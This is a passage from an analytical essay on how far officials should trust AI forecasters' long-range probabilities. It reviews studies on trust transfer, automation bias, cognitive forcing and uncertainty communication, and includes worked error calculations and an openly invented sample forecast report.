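*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the closest test of carrying trust from one task to another. In the study, 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. People whose belief in its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. If trust carried over between time horizons at the same rate, a short-term record that raised the official's belief in a system by 30 points would raise her starting belief in its long-range forecasts by 9 to 12 points.

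Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh in each task as the rational response. That seems too strict, since a system that does one task well is often good at others. Whether a third of the gain is the right amount to carry over depends on how closely a system's accuracy at one horizon predicts its accuracy at another, and nobody has measured this for AI forecasters over more than a few months.

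Distrust can spread in the same way. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. A widely publicized error in forecasting an election a month away could lead an official to dismiss a sound forecast about 2040.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that their trust in it varied by task and was lowest for drafting emails. They seem to have been reacting to the risk of sending a message they couldn't take back, rather than to evidence that the agent wrote badly. A forecast is only advice, so they might well have trusted one from the agent as they trusted its other advice.

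### Years without a correction

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues could correct anything they had wrongly carried over. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a new analysis of the same data, explains that they had ten trials per task and learned after each one whether the AI was right. Even so, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

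The official gets no such lessons from forecasts with a fourteen-year horizon. People often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but she can't yet see any mistakes in these forecasts. She will still see the system's short-term misses, which may lower her general trust in it without showing her how accurate its long-term forecasts are.

A few long-term questions resolve early, and their results can mislead. A question about whether something will happen "by 2040" can resolve as yes in any year, but it usually can't resolve as no until the deadline. Suppose a system gives 7% to each of 100 such events and is perfectly calibrated, so that seven of them happen, spread evenly over the fourteen years to 2040. After seven years, three or four have happened and none of the others has resolved. An official who scored only the resolved questions would get a very poor Brier score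 of 0.86, because the system gave 7% to events that all happened, and she might drop a perfectly calibrated system as a result. To judge it fairly, she would have to count the open questions too, and check whether three or four events in seven years is about what its forecasts implied.

The remaining results will arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the system that made the forecasts. A company selling AI forecasts in 2040 is unlikely to still be using its 2026 model, and the official will probably have changed jobs.

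### The same number with less behind it

A short-term test can show that events a system rates at 7% happen about 7% of the time. People who then receive a 7% estimate for a distant event cannot check whether this still holds. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, an experiment by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, suggests what they could lose. In it, 184 people were given 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the puzzles.

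The AI's confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles, where it was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by only 2 points on seven others, where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Participants followed more of the AI's wrong answers on those seven puzzles than on the first eight, and rejected far more of its right ones.

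Participants barely noticed whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated its usefulness at 2.21 on average when it did and 2.09 when it didn't. The level of confidence affected their ratings more, with averages of 2.48 when it was high and 1.87 when it was low. People who can't tell when a machine's confidence no longer reflects its accuracy are unlikely to find out by using the machine.

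The experiment exaggerates the effect of a forecaster losing its calibration on long-term questions. The AI's confidence was the opposite of what it should have been on all seven puzzles, but a poorly calibrated forecaster may still give higher probabilities to likelier events. The two conditions also used different puzzles, always in the same order, so differences between the puzzles could explain some of the gap. And the AI expressed its confidence in words, so the study can't show how people would treat a figure such as 7%.

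Long-term forecasts can contain information and still be of no benefit to a reader who takes them at face value. Suppose that a system gives a probability of 10% for half of its questions and 90% for the rest. Over three months, those events happen 10% and 90% of the time, which gives the system a very good Brier score of 0.09. Over ten years it gives the same probabilities, but the events happen 30% and 70% of the time. Its score is now 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% to everything. A reader who knew to treat 10% as 30% and 90% as 70% could improve the score to 0.21.

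Long-range forecasts can also depend on assumptions that matter little in the short run. In explaining its 7% estimate, FutureSearch called halving colds in fourteen years an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", according to Astral Codex Ten. Its forecast about medicine therefore includes a forecast about AI, the subject on which good forecasters have erred most clearly. Faster AI progress would hardly affect how many people catch colds next month, but it could change the answer for 2040.

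Researchers could test the whole chain without waiting fourteen years by using old long-range projections with known outcomes, such as 1990s forecasts of energy use or population. They would remove names and dates so that participants couldn't recall what happened. One group would learn how accurate the forecaster was one year ahead, another would learn how accurate it was ten years ahead, and a third would learn nothing about its accuracy. All three groups would then use its advice on ten-year questions. If the forecaster had a good one-year record and a poor ten-year one, the difference in weight of advice between the first two groups would measure how much misplaced trust the short record creates.

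### When the old weight does harm

In the earlier example, the official's typical error was 20 points, the machine's was 10, and their errors were independent, so the machine's estimate should have had a weight of 0.8. Suppose she gets used to giving it that weight on short-term questions and keeps doing so on long-term ones.

If the machine's typical error rises to 30 points at long range while hers stays at 20, the error of her combined estimate is

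√(0.8² × 30² + 0.2² × 20²) = √592 = 24.3 points

She would have done better to ignore the machine. But if both errors rise to 30 points, the same weight gives an error of 24.7 points, lower than the 30 she would have alone. The machine's error is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from the difference between its accuracy and hers.

The table adds a case in which both errors double, and a column for a person who always gives the machine a weight of 0.34, as participants did in one experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore.

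| Typical errors | Person alone | Weight of 0.34 | Weight of 0.8 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short term: person 20, machine 10 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 8.9 | 0.80 |
| Long term: person 20, machine 30 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 0.31 |
| Long term: person 30, machine 30 | 30.0 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 0.50 |
| Long term: person 40, machine 20 | 40.0 | 27.3 | 17.9 | 0.80 |

When both errors grow by the same factor, the best weight doesn't change, and trust from short-term questions carries over perfectly. A weight w makes the official worse off than ignoring the machine only if

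(machine's error / her error)² > (2 − w) / w

For a weight of 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the machine's long-term error would have to be more than about 1.22 times hers. For a weight of 0.34, it would have to be more than 2.2 times hers. People's habit of giving a machine too little weight therefore offers some protection against its long-term errors. The low weight reduces accuracy on short-term questions, but it is almost exactly right when the machine's error is 30 and the person's is 20.

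The bad case, in which the machine's error is 30 points and hers is 20, gets worse when both estimates draw on shared evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the old weight gives an error of 26.2 points. The best weight on the machine falls from 0.31 to 0.14, because its estimate is then a poorer reading of much the same evidence she used.

None of this would change the official's decision about colds. Her estimate is 20% and the machine's is 7%, so any weighted average of the two is above the 6% at which the programme breaks even. But if the machine had given 2%, putting a weight of 0.8 on its estimate would lower hers to 5.6%, and she would reject the programme. With a weight of 0.31, the best for the bad case, her estimate would be about 14% and she would fund it.

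She has no resolved long-term forecasts to measure her own error or the machine's, so she has to guess whose accuracy falls faster. The machine's may fall faster because much of its advantage on short-term questions comes from reading the latest news quickly and thoroughly, and this year's news is little help in predicting 2040. Her own may fall faster if her 20% partly reflects enthusiasm for the programme, or if she has never looked up how often such programmes succeed.

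### Reasons to use the forecast anyway

If the official rejects the machine's number, she still has to decide whether to fund the programme, and her choice will imply that its chance of success is above or below 6%. Her own judgement on long-term questions is untested too, and people's forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Giving the machine the weight it earned on short-term questions therefore does harm only if its long-term forecasts are clearly worse than hers.

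Scott Alexander partly shares this view in Astral Codex Ten. He has no doubt that an AI forecaster would predict the effects of mass immigration over many decades better than the average person, but he is less sure that it would beat the smart people a reader already trusts. This is an opinion, since he had no long-term results to go on either. Still, the comparison with trusted people is the right one for an official, who may be choosing between the machine and a good specialist.

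People may also use doubts about long-range accuracy to dismiss forecasts they dislike. Alexander gives the example of his own reaction to forecasts about a treaty between the United States and China, which his movement had recently put its money and energy into bringing about. FutureSearch gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. He had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at. He admits that this is "a bad look" in an essay complaining that other people will be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

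His reason is respectable, since specialists in AI have predicted its progress better than superforecasters have, and a treaty of this kind has no close precedent. But he raised no such objection to the forecasts of 7% and 8.8% for colds, which are just as long-term and also depend on the progress of AI. He compared those with a human superforecaster's estimate and called the agreement "not bad". A fair test is whether he would have set aside a 60% forecast for the treaty on the same grounds.

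He could also have accepted the forecast and kept working for a treaty. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the chance of success and how much a treaty would achieve. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% could justify a large budget if the benefits were big enough.

Selective doubt can bias decisions even when average reliance looks moderate. Suppose an official gives every programme she would like to fund a 20% chance of success, and the machine gives 30% for half of them and 10% for the other half. She gives the higher forecasts a weight of 0.8 and the lower ones no weight, dismissing them as too long-range to trust. Her final estimates are 28% for half of the programmes and 20% for the rest, an average of 24%, although her initial estimates and the machine's both averaged 20%. Her average weight of advice is 0.4, which a researcher would probably call cautious.

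### Uses outside the laboratory

Governments and companies have begun to use AI forecasts, but published accounts rarely say how far ahead the forecasts reach. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Some of Mantic's customers use its forecasts when deciding on trades. The newspaper does not give a time horizon for any of this work, but new regulation can take years, so the American company may be closer to the official's position than the traders are.

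Longer forecasts are published too. Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that he is following the company's forecast on whether the NASDAQ share index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. Another forecast is about which of several plans for AI, set out in a report about 2040, will come closest to what happens. De Neufville names no decision that rests on either forecast, so these examples don't show that anyone acts on them.

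He doubts that a single probability is much use to people making decisions. They also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. This matters more for long-term forecasts, where the official can't check 7% against results but can check some of the reasons behind it. FutureSearch's forecast, for example, relied partly on the project's plan to bring products to market in five to seven years or more. If the first trials start two years late, she will know well before 2040 that success has become less likely.

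Alexander expects defence analysts to start citing AI forecasts of whether a new fighter jet will find a use. Air forces commonly fly a jet for decades after choosing it, so officials would rely on such a forecast long before anyone could score it.

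## What helps people weigh a machine's probability correctly?

Only a few remedies have made people's final answers more accurate in experiments. Weather forecasts that include their uncertainty have led to better decisions, and explanations have helped when they made a machine's mistakes easy to spot. The evidence is weaker for making people think before they accept a machine's answer. In the best-known test, people caught more of the machine's errors, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A remedy that only makes people agree with the machine less can do harm, because on average people already give good advice too little weight.

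### Deciding before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of interrupting a quick judgement, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions of the task, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, participants saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Another version had no AI.

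| Participants who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing improved accuracy by 0.66 standard deviations, and participants followed its suggestion 48% of the time instead of 64%. They still did much worse on these questions than people without an AI. Across all questions, the gain was only 0.03 standard deviations, far too small to distinguish from chance.

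If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it probably did some harm when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also read the experiment as showing that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions. If the benefit and the harm stayed the same size, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points with an AI that was wrong on 10% of questions, and raise it by 7 points with one that was wrong on half. An old safeguard could therefore start to lower accuracy when an organisation replaces its AI with a better one.

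The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking a button. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions if they saw a machine's recommendation only after deciding on their own. But in a newer study, *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

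Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences were not significant. The participants who liked or trusted a version most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user preference might therefore choose the one that leads users to miss the most AI errors.

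Deciding first also gives the official a separate estimate to combine with the machine's. If she sees the machine's 7% before forming a view, her own estimate might be close to it, perhaps 9%, and add very little.

### When relying less makes people less accurate

The effect of a remedy depends on how much people relied on the machine before. Suppose a remedy halves the weight everyone gives the machine. Suppose also that a person's own typical error is 20 points, and that their errors are independent of the machine's. The table compares someone who usually gives the machine a weight of 0.34, as participants did in one of the advice experiments, with someone who copies it.

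| Usual weight on the machine | Machine's typical error | Person's final error before the remedy | Person's final error after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10 points | 13.6 points | 16.7 points |
| 0.34 | 30 points | 16.7 points | 17.4 points |
| 1 | 10 points | 10.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 1 | 30 points | 30.0 points | 18.0 points |

A remedy that makes people rely less on the machine in every case helps only those who copy an inaccurate machine. People who already give the machine little weight become less accurate, even when the machine's errors are larger than their own. A good remedy would make people follow the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong. An experiment that counts only how often people accept wrong answers can't distinguish between these two kinds of remedy.

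### Explanations that expose mistakes

In several earlier experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's suggestions, right or wrong, even though an explanation should help them spot bad advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check an explanation if that is much easier than doing the task themselves, and otherwise may accept the machine's answer without checking.

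They tested the idea with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people shown the route accepted fewer wrong exits and, in an unplanned analysis, were also more accurate overall. A route written out as "left, left, up" and so on was no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

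Most explanations of forecasts are hard to check, more like the written directions than the blue line. The system that gave 7% for the colds question cited 212 sources, and an official who spent three minutes on each would need more than ten hours. If the developer instead quoted the passages behind the three facts that moved the estimate most, the official could find a misread table or an outdated trial in a few minutes. She still couldn't verify the 7% itself, because no error in a forecast is as obvious as a line drawn through a wall.

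Explaining a machine's weaknesses can also backfire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it. A forecast might likewise seem more reliable if it ends with a frank paragraph about its limits.

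### Holding people responsible for accuracy

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people who were held accountable followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer unannounced events. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, this worked only when participants were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Those accountable for keeping a symbol on a moving target instead made more errors. Extra checking was very likely to improve accuracy in this experiment because the other instruments were always right, but an official who checks a forecast has no such instruments.

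The effect may not extend to professionals, since making pilots accountable made no significant difference in the earlier study by Mosier and colleagues. Evidence on paying people for accuracy is also mixed. Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid them 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze, but payments had no significant effect on the radiologists who worked with an AI.

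Accountability can also increase deference. People who had to report a house's value to a lender gave more weight to an algorithm with no stated track record than did people deciding for themselves whether to sell. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider computed risk scores especially reliable but preferred to use them, because the scores reduced the personal and professional risks of a decision. They also describe American doctors who fear that prescribing against a system's recommendation will get them flagged as overprescribers.

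A department that required written reasons only from officials who departed from the AI forecast would create the same pressure. It could instead require reasons whether they accept or reject the forecast, so that accepting 7% takes as much work as rejecting it. Holding the official responsible for accuracy is harder, because nobody will know the outcome until 2040. The department could score her on questions that resolve sooner, but her accuracy on those, like the machine's, may not carry over to 2040.

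### Uncertainty about the event and about the probability

The best evidence for showing uncertainty comes from weather forecasts. In research that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012, people used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) cites this research among the evidence that people make better decisions when a forecast includes probabilities. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports further weather and climate experiments with the same general result, although the best way to express uncertainty varied with the situation.

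In an invented case, salting a road costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $5,000, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of a freeze is above 20%. A forecast low of 34°F, two degrees above freezing, doesn't by itself show whether the chance is above 20%. If such forecasts have a typical error of three degrees, the chance is about 25% and the road is worth salting, but with a typical error of two degrees the chance is about 16%.

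Showing people a range can also help. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* reports three experiments in which some participants saw upper and lower limits for the temperature, with the probability that it would fall between them. They were better at recognising unreliable forecasts and more decisive than people who saw a single temperature.

These results don't directly support putting a range around an AI forecaster's probability. A 7% chance that colds will halve already expresses uncertainty, as does a 25% chance of a freeze. A range of 3 to 15% would add uncertainty about the probability itself. Meteorologists can test a temperature range by counting how often the temperature falls inside it, but a probability range can't be tested this way because nobody observes the true chance that colds will halve.

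Such a range need not affect a single yes-or-no decision. If the system's best estimate is 7% after accounting for all uncertainty, the official's programme has an expected gain of $10 million whether the range is 6 to 8% or 3 to 15%. The range matters when she combines the estimate with her own or decides whether to investigate further. If her typical error is 10 percentage points and her errors are independent of the machine's, the best weight for the machine's estimate is 0.99 when its typical error is 1 point and 0.5 when it is 10.

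A range for the number of colds would be more useful. A system might give an 80% probability that Americans will catch between 60% and 110% as many colds in 2040 as they do now. Researchers could score such ranges if someone counted the colds, and the official could see how likely smaller reductions were. Such a range is also closer to what the weather experiments tested.

Tests with AI advice have given mixed results. Calibrated confidence statements helped people in the logic-puzzle experiment, and explanations reworded to match a model's internal confidence helped people judge its answers. But in the meal experiment, telling participants how confident the AI was when it was unsure did not make them significantly more accurate than an explanation alone.

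Developers could also show the separate runs behind a forecast. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024) describes early evidence that people predict trends successfully when a chart shows several forecasts together. But the spread between runs doesn't show any error that all the runs share.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues think automation bias can be wrong for reasons other than the errors it causes. They distinguish a weak form, in which someone follows a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to find, from a strong form, in which someone follows the machine even after considering that evidence. They regard the weak form as negligence. They argue that the strong form interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high.

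Their argument about autonomy begins with a radiologist who is confident that a lump in a patient's lung looks dangerous but sends him home because a system classifies it as benign. She acts against her own belief, so in that sense she no longer governs her own actions. They concede that this doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely believes the system is more reliable than she is. Her autonomy comes into doubt only if she keeps deferring to the system, and trusting it just as much, as its mistakes accumulate. They also blame institutions that always make people justify disagreeing with the system, because those people get less practice at judging for themselves and may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

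The argument about duty is that anyone making a decision that could gravely harm someone should be able to justify it with reasons about that case. Jovchevski and colleagues don't think it is enough to say that the system has usually been right. The human is there to weigh the case, and she doesn't do that if she approves whatever the machine recommends.

Both arguments apply better to a machine that gives instructions than to one that gives a probability. An official who moves from 20% to 10% after seeing a machine's estimate of 7% is still using her judgement, because she has weighed that estimate as evidence alongside her own. A machine's accuracy on similar cases is also a good reason to think it is right about a new one, and a patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about who reached it. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves accept that deference can be rational when a system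 clearly outperforms people on a task they can't verify. Their argument about duty is stronger for a forecast about 2040, because the official can't point to a record of accurate forecasts made fourteen years ahead and so owes the public other reasons.

They also judge deference partly by its results. In the study of pathologists, they count the 38 changes that replaced a right answer with a wrong one as strong automation bias, but not the 29 that corrected a mistake. The pathologists deferred to the AI in both sets of changes, and a bad outcome doesn't show that they trusted it more than its accuracy justified.

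A trust game that they cite is better evidence that an AI label can override people's own judgement. Participants used another player's past choices to judge whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

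Jovchevski and colleagues propose two ways to interrupt such deference. A reflection machine prompts the user with questions, such as why the system gave its answer and what it may have overlooked. A defeater, a term from philosophy for a reason to give up a belief, gives the user evidence against the answer. This evidence may cast doubt on the data behind a forecast, such as the fact that the newest source on vaccines is three years old. Or it may support a different conclusion, such as trials that suggest a chance well above 7%.

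They report no experiment of their own on either tool. They acknowledge that users may answer the questions mechanically, that too much counter-evidence may overwhelm users, and that some decisions leave no time for reflection. Evidence for the questions can look stronger than it is. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people rely less on an AI when they must consider why it might be wrong, but none of the three forcing designs in their published results asked people to do that.

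Counter-evidence improves accuracy only if it appears more often, or looks more convincing, when the machine is wrong. A language model can write an objection to any forecast. If its objections to good forecasts are as persuasive as its objections to bad ones, they will lower the weight people give to both. Developers could check whether its objections to bad forecasts are more persuasive by testing them on questions whose outcomes are known before showing objections to anyone.

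### What a forecast report could show

A forecast report could give the official some of the information she needs to decide how much weight to give the probability, but it should probably not tell her what to do. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, concluded that automation bias tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports people's analysis.

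The table below gives an example for a ten-year question about a step toward halving colds, and all its figures and findings are invented. The last column shows which items have some experimental support and which are only reasonable.

| Item | Illustrative entry | Grounds for showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the US drug regulator license a vaccine against the common cold by 31 December 2036, according to its public list? | Reasonable |
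| Forecast | 12% | Tested with weather forecasts |
| Ten separate runs | From 11% to 41%, with an average of 24% | Early tests with charts of trends |
| Recalibration | Lowers 24% to 12%, using a formula fitted to questions that resolved within six months | Reasonable |
| Record up to six months ahead | 180 resolved medical questions, with a Brier score of 0.08 against 0.11 for simple base rates | Tests show that a stated record changes reliance |
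| Record from six months to two years ahead | 15 resolved medical questions, with a Brier score of 0.14 against 0.13 for simple base rates | Reasonable |
| Record beyond two years | No resolved questions | Reasonable |
| Simple base rate | 3 of 50 comparable vaccine projects succeeded within ten years, or 6% | Reasonable |
| What would change the estimate | A successful mid-stage trial by the end of 2030, which has a 25% chance, would raise it to 36%. Without one it would fall to 4%. | Reasonable |
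| Facts that mattered most | Three short quotations, each with a date and a link | Tested with mazes |
| Evidence against the forecast | A trial already under way covers many more strains of the virus than earlier ones did | Proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues |

In this example, recalibration halved the system's average estimate, and the official has no evidence from the record that the formula suits a ten-year question. Fifteen questions are also too few to establish that the system does worse than base rates beyond six months.

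She can treat 6%, 12% and 24% as three plausible estimates and see whether her decision changes between them. If she would fund the vaccine at all three, she doesn't need to investigate further. If she would fund it only above 10%, she should check whether the 50 earlier projects were comparable and ask the developer to justify the correction.

The entry on what would change the estimate lets her quickly check the forecast for contradictions. A 25% chance of 36% and a 75% chance of 4% average to 12%, as they should. The entry also gives her something to look for in 2030, six years before the question resolves. If the trial succeeds, she can raise her estimate without waiting for a new forecast.

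A full report could also be too long to use. LeClerc quotes Michael Walsh, a US Army Corps of Engineers general, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track did not help his organisation. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. For the official, that probably means putting the forecast, the base rate and the record at the relevant horizon first, and leaving the separate runs and sources for when the decision is close.

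Researchers could test which items are worth including in the report by giving participants different versions of it for old questions whose outcomes the participants don't know. They would need to include both good and bad forecasts and measure the error of participants' final estimates. An item that made people more sceptical of every forecast would fail the test if it reduced accuracy on the good forecasts more than it improved it on the bad ones.
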